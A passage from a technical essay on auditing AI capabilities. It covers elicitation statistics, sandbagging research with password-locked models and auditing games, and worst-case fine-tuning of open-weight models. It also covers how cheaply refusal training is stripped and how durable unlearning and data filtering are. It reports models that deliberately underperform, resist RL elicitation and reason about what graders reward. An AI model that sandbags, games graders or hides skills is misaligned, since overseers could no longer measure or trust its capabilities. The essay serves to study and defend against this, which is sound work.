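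Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. But a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, so the absence of such reasoning is only weak evidence that the model isn't acting on them.

These habits also distort measurements of capability. Cheating inflates a score, although it may reveal another skill, such as breaking into computers. Scores can also be too low because a model didn't try hard. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a personal assessment rather than an experiment, suggests that AI models barely try on tasks that are very hard to check. An auditor could detect both problems by running the same task with and without an obvious grader, and by having a person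 read a sample of the successes and failures.

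## When a failed attempt shows that a skill is absent

A model that can't do a task and a model that barely tries produce the same record of failures. An auditor who treats that record as evidence that a skill is absent can be wrong in two ways. The auditor may have made too few attempts to catch a rare success, but the auditor can calculate that risk. Or the procedure may have been unable to bring out the skill however often the auditor repeated it, which is much harder to check.

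### What 300 failures rule out

Suppose a model fails 300 independent attempts at a task. If its chance of success on each attempt were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If an AI system fails a task in all of 300 attempts, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%. At any higher rate, the auditor would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. After n failures and no successes, the limit is roughly 3/n, so it is about 10% after 30 failures and about 0.1% after 3,000.

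A success rate just under 1% could still matter, because someone who made another 300 attempts at that rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that a user has less than a 5% chance of ever succeeding, an auditor needs about 58 times as many failures as the user will make attempts (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58). If the user makes 1,000 attempts, the auditor needs about 58,000 failures.

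RL runs make even more attempts than that. The starting model's 12,800 failures in Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment put its success rate below about 0.023%. At that upper limit, about 80 of the 346,000 programs that the RL run sampled before the jump would have been correct.

The limit also applies only to the mix of tasks the auditor used. The same 300 failures can support quite different conclusions:

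| How the auditor used the 300 attempts | What the failures show, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each of 300 randomly chosen tasks | The average success rate on such tasks is below 1% |
| 100 attempts at each of 3 randomly chosen tasks | The rate on any one of the three is below 3%, but the model may be able to do up to 63% of the other tasks |
| 300 attempts at one task | The rate on that task is below 1% |

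Even a test with the widest range of tasks can miss a skill, because a low average success rate may come from a few tasks that the model always solves. If only 10 of the 300 tasks involved breaking into computers, the upper limit on the model's success rate for that kind of task is 26%.

The attempts have to be independent, too. If a bug in the scaffold breaks every run, 300 failures give no more evidence than one. If the scorer misses half of the correct answers, the limit doubles to about 2%.

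This arithmetic applies only to the procedure that was tested. In one of AISI's simulated network attacks, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. An auditor who had recorded 300 failures at 10 million tokens each could have correctly concluded that the success rate at that budget was below 1%, but would have learned almost nothing about the rate at 50 million.

### Bounding what people could do and what inputs could bring out

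Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test sets an upper bound on what a model can do. Clymer's 2025 essay for Redwood Research, *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, describes what an auditor would have to show to treat a result as an upper bound anyway. The bound is on a measure of harm in a particular setting, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that a coding model inserts into its company's software each month. The developer tests the model on a similar task, tries to draw out its best performance, and extrapolates to the real setting.

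Clymer distinguishes two purposes for such a test. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that people could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. A red team stands in for those people, so the main question is whether its skill and labour at least match theirs. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches any lone terrorist, but it doesn't outmatch the whole community of people who modify open models, so the worst case for a released model needs its own tests.

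"Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates what the model could do in response to inputs it gets in ordinary use, even if nobody is trying to misuse it. A more skilled red team isn't enough to establish this, because the model may behave differently in the test than in use. The auditor needs some reason to think the test would have exposed the difference.

An auditor can support the claim that a model failed because it lacks a skill by prompting a helpful-only version of the model. The auditor lists everything that might make the model do worse than it can, and argues that the helpful-only training removed most of it. This works reasonably well for a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, because that reluctance would appear throughout the training and the developer would correct it. It works badly for a model that underperforms on only a few tasks, since the training may never include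 them.

The other way is to fine-tune the model on some tasks and measure it on others. According to Clymer, the result is an upper bound only if three things hold:

1. The training tasks resemble the test tasks closely enough that a model that underperforms on the test also underperforms in training.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance, through a lower reward or a higher loss.
3. Training actually removes the underperformance it penalises.

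Splitting the tasks at random doesn't guarantee that the training tasks resemble the test tasks. Suppose an auditor has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five, and the model underperforms on only one of the ten. Half the time, that task ends up in the test set, and the training may not correct the underperformance. The auditor can't simply train on near-copies of the test tasks, because that might teach the model the skill. Avoiding this means accepting a higher risk of failing to elicit a skill the model already has.

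### Ordinary ways for training to fall short

Clymer worries less about models that cleverly interfere with their own training than about "more boring failures". For example, human demonstrations may not suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. An auditor who trained an agent to work like the experts might make it worse at the tasks, and would then report the lower score as the most the agent could do.

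Similarly, if human graders can't tell the model's best work from its second-best, the reward doesn't penalise the second-best. Graders can partly make up for this by taking longer, since a person can spend a week judging what an agent produced in five minutes. But the extra time is of limited help if the model is much better at the task than the grader.

Good demonstrations are also expensive, so there may be too few of them. And if a model underperforms on, say, one training task in 1,000, training may not correct this, because doing so would barely lower the average loss. An auditor looking for one dangerous skill could care about exactly that task.

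This sort of training may not work at all for some skills. Clymer gives the example of a model that keeps learning from its context over a month of work. The model might have picked up this ability as a side effect of learning over shorter periods, and developers may have no workable way to train it on month-long tasks. The auditor could then see the model fail, train it to overcome the failure as well as anybody can, and still have no upper bound on the model's ability.

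### Deliberate underperformance

A low score can also be intentional. This is usually called sandbagging, which van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues define in *AI Sandbagging* (2025) as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". They point out that the developer, as well as the model, may have a reason to want a low score. Carmakers have had the same incentive, and Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions from regulators.

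Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes sandbagging, in which a model does worse than it could, from the more common worry that a misaligned model does well on a task for the wrong reasons. Developers already put great effort into making models better at tasks, so they may train sandbagging away by accident. A model that sandbagged on only a few tasks would be more likely to keep doing so, but its scores on those tasks might look oddly low.

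How odd a failure looks depends on what the auditor expected. Clymer suggests comparing a model's scores with the trend from earlier models and with its results on easier and harder problems. A skill that nobody has measured before has no trend, so the auditor could instead forecast the score from the model's general abilities. But those forecasts were too rough on new benchmarks for an auditor to conclude much from a single surprising failure.

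Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to check whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score near chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this method to language models. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets about 25 right, and would get 10 or fewer less than once in 7,000 tests. A model that scores 10 almost certainly has some information about the right answers, so in this one situation a very low score is evidence that a skill is present.

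When told to underperform, the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A score well below chance is still a strong warning of deliberate underperformance, but a score at chance doesn't rule it out. Checking for below-chance scores also doesn't work on open-ended tasks such as programming, where guessing would score close to zero anyway.

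### Checking the method on locked models

An auditor can find out whether an elicitation method works by trying it on a model with a known hidden skill. Researchers build such "locked" models to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then try to reach that score without the password.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested locked models on programming, maths, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. Most of the locked models had 7 billion parameters. They count a model as having a skill if some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't supply the skill itself, brings it out. For translating single French words, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French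 dictionary in the prompt is not.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because each answer is a single letter, which holds little information and is easy to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's answers as demonstrations, the locked model outperformed the weaker model but never reached the level it showed with the password, no matter how many examples they added. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 Anthropic evaluation that tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills after fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. Good demonstrations could also fail. On the code-explanation task, even the reference answers left a large gap, probably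 because the model couldn't imitate them well.

When a model had several hidden skills, training it on one usually recovered them all, even when each had its own password. But training on tasks where nothing was hidden did little to recover the skills hidden on other tasks. This is close to Clymer's point about resemblance, and it is a problem for an auditor with no list of uses, who may well be training on the wrong tasks.

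Greenblatt and colleagues also tried RL, for cases where an auditor can recognise a right answer but can't write one. RL recovered most of the skill in programming and code explanation. It did much worse in maths, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution for RL to strengthen.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) compared a wider range of methods and introduced a second type of locked model that was harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill in both types, while steering the model's activations failed. On programming, only fine-tuning worked on the harder type. Combining methods seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. Steering did bring out hidden skills in the small image generators that Park and colleagues studied, so its failure here may not carry over to other kinds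 of model.

### An auditing game with honest models

In those experiments, the researchers knew that every model was hiding something. Real auditors don't know whether a model is hiding anything, so *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included honest models. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. The other three were honest, though two of them had odd habits meant to look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were underperforming and on which tests.

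The second team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and recommended releasing only one model, which was underperforming on most of the tests. Prompting was particularly misleading because even irrelevant text, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised the scores of honest models.

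The team was 95% confident that one of the honest models was sandbagging. That model was a copy of the small model the team was using as its honest reference, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected more from a model of that size, so it treated ordinary failures as suspicious.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It now got two of the five right. The most useful method was to train a model on one correct demonstration of a task and see how much its score rose. This restored the full performance of both underperforming models on the tasks where they held back. The team ran out of time to try it on one of the two models, and Taylor and colleagues established the result for that model only after the game.

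The method was less reliable as a detector, because honest models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 percentage points on a hard science test, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. The team also kept whichever training pass gave the largest gain on the test, which tends to exaggerate every model's gains. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, but the computer opponent always played the same way, so the demonstration accidentally taught models a winning sequence they could copy move for move.

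The size of a gain after training did not always reflect how much a model had underperformed. The model that underperformed on most of the tests gained more on those where it had underperformed more. But the other underperforming model gained about 35 points on a hacking test after training, while the password raised its score by only 13.

Training on a different task helped only when the underperformance was broad. The model that held back on most tests improved by 17 points on the hacking test after training on a single science answer. The model that held back only on hacking didn't improve on that test after training on other tasks, and the team wrongly cleared it.

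Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the task itself to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they have detected it. This suits a capability audit, which aims to find out what a model can do and is less concerned with why it first scored low. It also takes far less training than fine-tuning at many data sizes. An auditor could run one short training job for each machine-written task family that has an answer key, using one version of the task for the demonstration and the other for the test.

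### Training when nobody can supply the best answers

In the auditing game, the demonstrations came from a stronger model, which an auditor of the most capable model available would not have. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd et al., 2026) tested whether weaker supervisors are enough, using problems from competition maths, graduate-level science and competitive programming.

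According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, the researchers built their underperforming models from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They used GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B as supervisors. The table gives the share of full performance that each kind of training recovered.

| Training | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
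| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning on Llama 3.1-8B's answers, maths only | 40% |
| Fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's answers, then RL | 88–99% |

RL alone nearly always failed, because the model learned to write answers that convinced the weak supervisor without being right. The result with ten verified answers is the most encouraging for auditors, because experts could probably produce ten correct solutions to most tasks that people can do, though not to tasks that no person can do.

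These figures depend on the model being unable to tell training from ordinary use. When Ryd and colleagues let the model tell the two apart and used the weaker supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science. This dependence matters more than a few years ago because models have become better at recognising tests. The Decoder cites Anthropic's model card for Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence.

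In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that specially built models could resist RL meant to elicit a skill, but that fine-tuning on supervised examples quickly recovered it. A flat reward curve during RL is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a skill, unless the auditor has also tried fine-tuning on supervised examples.

### Whether planted skills resemble natural ones

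Researchers study planted skills because they know of few natural cases in which elicitation failed. But a skill hidden on purpose may be unusually easy to find. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons, including that a locked model can follow one simple rule about when to perform well, whereas a natural skill might depend on context in much more complicated ways. They also note that they trained their models specifically to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill easier to elicit.

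They tested part of this worry with 18-million-parameter models that learned to apply chains of simple functions. Some models learned the whole skill before the researchers hid part of it, and others were locked from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. The difference is modest, but it comes from a toy task and very small models.

A more basic difference is that naturally latent skills can be incomplete, while a locked model has a complete skill that only needs switching on. Park and colleagues' image generator could already produce women in hats but hadn't yet connected that skill to the prompt. Qu's Gemma model could carry out each operation but had only a few complete solutions to build on. Recovering a complete skill from one example doesn't show that one example would be enough for a partly connected one.

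Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares test models that show a planted behaviour equally often but differ widely in ordinary conversation. In one pair, both models showed the behaviour about 71% of the time, but one kept repeating itself when answering everyday questions. Some planted behaviours also disappear after unrelated training, such as training a model to talk like a pirate. If almost any training would have removed the behaviour, an elicitation method's success is little evidence that the method is good.

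The bias runs in both directions. The models in the auditing game had learned directly when to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to underperform might have to reason about it in writing, where an auditor could read it. Taylor and colleagues accept that real cases could be easier to detect for this reason, or harder if the model adapted to the auditor's methods. They also built both underperforming models from the same Llama model.

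Clymer points out that researchers can check recovery only up to a level of performance they have already seen. Better planting won't remove this limit, because researchers can't plant a skill they don't know how to bring out. Locked models are therefore better for rejecting methods than for approving them. A method that fails on a locked model is clearly inadequate, but one that succeeds could still miss a natural skill.

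### From a failed search to a probability

How much a failed search should lower an auditor's estimate depends on how often the search would have found the skill if it were there. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20% chance that a model has some skill, and that the method finds such skills 90% of the time. The chance that the model has the skill after a failed search is

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 2.4%.

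The answer is quite sensitive to the detection rate:

| How often the method finds the skill when it is there | Chance that the model has the skill after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 22% | 16% |

The last row has some statistical basis. In the auditing game, one demonstration recovered the skill in both underperforming models. With two successes out of two, the true detection rate could still be as low as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a method with that rate would succeed both times in about 5% of cases (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Ten out of ten would raise that lower bound to 74%, and an auditor would need 59 successes in a row to put it above 95%.

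Those rates would apply only to locked models. Nobody has measured the detection rate for natural latent skills, though GPT-3's arithmetic is one that the methods of 2020 missed. The auditor therefore has to assume a rate and should state the assumption next to the result.

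## Estimating what others could unlock after release

If an audit misses a skill in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and nobody could recall the copies.

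Once a model's weights are published, anyone can switch off the filters supplied with it, and anyone with enough computing power can train it further. The auditor therefore has to estimate the abilities of the best model that other people could make from it, including with methods not yet invented.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging open-weight models by what a well-resourced outsider could get from them through fine-tuning. It is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The framework points out that ordinary users don't need the skill to modify a model themselves, because a professional team can remove its safeguards once and publish the result for anyone to download.

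### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of it that a capable outsider could make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used RL to train a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, the third area it tracks, because the model was far from the danger threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to get it there.

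OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models, to help judge whether the modified model was dangerous in absolute terms. The company had already judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. It also compared the modified model with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba to see how much the release would add to what people could already download.

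In biology, the modified model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. On these, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one open model already scored at or near the level of unmodified gpt-oss.

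Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from using a web browser. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat the human experts. Testing only the released version would have revealed almost nothing about what the weights could do.

Extra training helped much less in cybersecurity. The modified model scored slightly higher on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain could have been due to chance, and it still scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and more elaborate ways of choosing between answers, but none of these added more than four points. They estimated by extrapolation that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical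 for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights, but they don't present the test as a complete risk assessment.

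The comparison with other open models has two weaknesses. The first is that Wallace and colleagues modified only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what people could already make from its rivals. That would exaggerate how much gpt-oss added, which is the safer error. The second is that small increases can add up. If each new release is allowed to score 3 points above the best existing open model, ten releases could raise the best score by 30 points without any of them looking important. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

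### What the test assumed about outsiders

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good RL software, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

The assumed budget is large for a small group but not for a government. OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. An attacker at the upper end of the budget could therefore have paid for the original training run, and would mainly have lacked the expertise.

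OpenAI's training software was probably better than most outsiders', which makes the estimate more cautious, but its data may have been worse than a determined specialist's. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as fairly small, with gaps in the skills covered. They also say that further pretraining, including on documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might have added more than RL did.

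Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, examined the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent. It declined a recommendation to use stronger scaffolding in all the tests because it expected little further gain. That judgement applied to the scaffolds of 2025, but anyone who builds a better one can still use it with the released weights.

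The cybersecurity result depends heavily on the kind of training OpenAI tried. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time, using tools and persisting with a promising approach. Training on hacking puzzles did little to improve these skills, but broader training might have helped.

Z.AI's models offer some evidence for this. According to the model page for *GLM-5.3*, released in August 2026, it has the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and all its gains came from later training. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws, and the page says that its cyber skills developed faster than Z.AI expected. Few outsiders could match Z.AI's data and experience, but an auditor who had tried only a short run of hacking exercises on GLM-5.2 could have badly underestimated what its base model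 could become.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release. The US company Thinking Machines has since reported a similar but narrower test of Inkling, which it released in July 2026.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own tests of Inkling, work by four outside organisations, and versions of the model trained to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that these versions could do no more in the dangerous areas than existing open models. As described, however, the fine-tuning only removed refusals, while OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to become more capable in each area. Inkling's test is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's about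 how much capability a specialist could add.

It is also hard to check, because the company's account includes no scores. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) wrote that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from US laboratories.

Most of the public evidence on GLM-5.2 came from governments, after the weights were available. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, finished its assessment 22 days after the release. It rated the model's cyber skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model about four months older.

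AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports much the same result on short hacking tasks and a gap of nearly seven months on simulated network attacks. Open models had trailed by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also found that the models' safeguards were hardly an obstacle.

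How often someone could attempt an attack depends partly on cost. By AISI's figures, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A user could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, although V4-Pro got less far in the attack on average.

Z.AI was more cautious with GLM-5.3, delaying the release of the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write, selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI then offered wider access through its own service before releasing the weights. A staged release gives auditors a chance to see what new skills real users find in the model while the developer can still withhold the weights,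 but two weeks is a short time for that.

There is still no agreed method for estimating the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to make such an estimate rigorously. Tse and colleagues write that attacks on a model's weights give tighter upper bounds than ordinary tests. But these are upper bounds only if nobody else can unlock more capability than the auditor did.

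### Limiting what further training can bring back

A developer can also try to limit what outsiders could unlock. It can train the model to refuse, try to remove knowledge from the finished model, or keep the relevant text out of pretraining. Researchers compare these methods by training each protected model further and measuring how soon the skill returns. They often measure this time in training steps, each of which updates the weights once on a small batch of examples.

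| Method | How it holds up under further training | Cost to useful skills |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | About 100 examples have been enough to undo it | The skill remains, but the model declines some requests to use it |
| Removing knowledge after training | Usually fails within dozens of steps; the best methods last several hundred in outside tests | Small for some methods, large for those that survive repeated fine-tuning |
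| Filtering pretraining data | Still resisted after 10,000 steps in one study | None found on unrelated tests, though the filter discarded 8–9% of documents |

Refusal training is the least durable safeguard because it leaves the skill in place, so an outsider can remove the refusals with little or no loss of capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its score on a difficult science test.

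Removing knowledge from a finished model, often called "unlearning", is more ambitious. Developers of unlearning methods often report that a model withstood hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same methods, even the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

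Some of these methods fail even when the new training data is unrelated to the forbidden subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a chosen subject comes up. Training the model on general encyclopedia text quickly undid the protection. That text could hardly have taught the model the specialised biology in the test, so the knowledge must still have been in the model, and almost any further training could unlock it.

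O'Brien and colleagues also tested filtering the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, identical except for their data and safeguards. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might contain unwanted biology. The strictest filter discarded all the flagged documents, while another used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

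The test covered specialised but fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models judged each answer separately, they did no better than chance. They still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as the circuit-breaking models could withstand. Training on general text did not bring the knowledge back either. Filtering did not measurably lower scores on tests outside biology, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing so many documents could have effects those tests missed.

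But these were weak models. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it scored 50% on a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, so there was not much knowledge to remove. A larger model might learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on that test, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

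Running 10,000 steps is not a high barrier either, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to obtain, and note that the dataset and test they used cost over $200,000 to make. But one well-funded group could pay this once and publish the retrained model for everyone else.

OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It had removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After both were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, which tested removing nearly all the data on a subject rather than halving it.

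Casper and colleagues observe that, in the studies so far, the effects of filtering out a whole field of science or engineering seem to last, while the effects of filtering for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxic language do not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise facts from a small number of documents but can pick up a tendency from almost anywhere.

Developers can also combine methods. Filtering followed by circuit breaking gave O'Brien and colleagues their best results across a range of attacks. Adding false information about the subject to the training data worked less well and sometimes raised the filtered models' scores. Tse and colleagues describe work from 2026 in which researchers train selected skills into separate modules that a developer can leave out of the published model. So far, researchers have shown this only at a small scale.

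### What a filter cannot exclude

A training-data filter removes only what someone thought to exclude. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs from thousands of documents that experts had already linked to one kind of risk. Neither an auditor looking for unknown skills nor the developer choosing the training data has such a collection. If an audit finds a dangerous skill after pretraining, the developer would have to filter the data and train the model again.

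Filtering also works better for some skills than others. Thinking Machines argues that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out. It adds that a sufficiently capable model might still derive some of what a filter removed. Hacking is harder to separate from useful work, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. If Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements, as Anthropic has said, no filter could have prevented them without removing much of what made the model useful.

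The missing information may also reach the model through its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well, because they could still use a text on a subject largely missing from their training data. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

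Answering a question from a supplied passage is much easier than carrying out a long project. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a document may not need a model to read it. Human experts are also better than novices at finding and using information in their own field, so a filtered model given the same documents as an unfiltered one might still do worse. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models. Until there is one, an auditor should test a filtered model with relevant documents in its prompt, both before and after fine-tuning.

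## When audits happen and what auditors can see

The developer of a model usually decides when auditors can test it, which version they get and how long they can keep it. These decisions can cause auditors to miss a skill as easily as a poor prompt can. Companies and governments have started to write rules for these decisions, but most of the rules cover dangers that have already been identified.

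### One model from plan to re-test

Auditors get a different view of a model at each stage of its development and use. Suppose a developer plans a model in January, pretrains it from March to June, and trains it with RL in July and August. The developer's staff start using it in September, customers get it in November, and auditors test it again the following May.

| When | What a test can reveal | What it can miss |
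|---|---|---|
| January: forecast | When a skill that developers already measure might reach a worrying level | Any skill that nobody measures |
| March to June: checkpoints | When a skill forms, and skills that later fade | Skills that later training will add |
| End of June: base model | Skills that anyone with these weights could draw out, and much of what a short RL run could make reliable | Skills that a long or carefully staged RL run could build |
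| August: after RL | Skills close to those that users will get, including long tasks with tools | Skills of the base model that RL has made rarer |
| September: internal use | What the model does with real tools and permissions over weeks of work | Skills that the staff have no reason to use |
| November: release | What the finished product can do, with and without its safeguards | What customers will build around it |
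| May: re-test | What new tools, larger budgets and new methods have added | Skills that need methods nobody has invented yet |

Thorough tests at every stage would cost too much, so developers screen models with cheap tests first. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that better automated tests and training metrics could show which models need a fuller assessment. AISI has suggested testing a model when it beats the previous best scores on general benchmarks, even during training, and when its developer first lets customers fine-tune it.

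Screening before a full assessment can cause auditors to miss skills that the assessment would have found. If a screen detects a certain skill half the time, and the full assessment detects it 90% of the time but runs only after a warning from the screen, together they detect the skill only 45% of the time.

Audits are also hard to schedule in the last weeks before release. If an auditor needs 20 working days with the finished model and the release is at the start of November, the developer has to hand the model over in early October. If the developer keeps training it during those four weeks, customers will get a version that the auditor never tested.

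### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, has detailed rules on timing and elicitation. The Code is voluntary and describes one way to meet the EU AI Act's obligations for the most advanced models. Those obligations apply to developers whether or not they sign the Code. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these fines are for breaking the Act, so a developer that skipped one of the Code's tests could argue that it had met its obligations another way.

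Enforcement also takes staff. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who had chaired this chapter's drafting urged the EU's AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 people and complained that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. An office without such a person could easily be slow to notice an AI skill that no rule mentions.

Signatories run light tests throughout a model's life at "trigger points" they choose, such as a date, an amount of training compute or the addition of a tool. They also carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market. Only this assessment has to meet the Code's standards for elicitation. In the example above, staff could therefore use the model for two months after only light tests, unless one of those tests gave a reason to look further. Plain prompts missed the women in hats for most of a training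 run, so a light test could easily miss a skill.

Measure 3.2 comes closest to requiring a search for unknown skills. It calls for open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But this testing is part of analysing a risk the developer has already identified. The measure also sets no minimum amount of testing, so an afternoon of exploration and a search through thousands of machine-written tasks might both count.

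Appendix 3 covers elicitation in the full assessment. Signatories have to use state-of-the-art methods to reduce both under-elicitation and sandbagging, and the appendix mentions fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and extra computation as examples. They must meet two minimum standards:

- Their elicitation has to be at least as good as that of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study.
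- The test conditions have to match the expected use, including the tools and scaffolds in products that the developer plans or that already use similar models.

The second standard gives no guidance on a skill with no known use. The first applies only after somebody has written a scenario in which a person misuses the skill.

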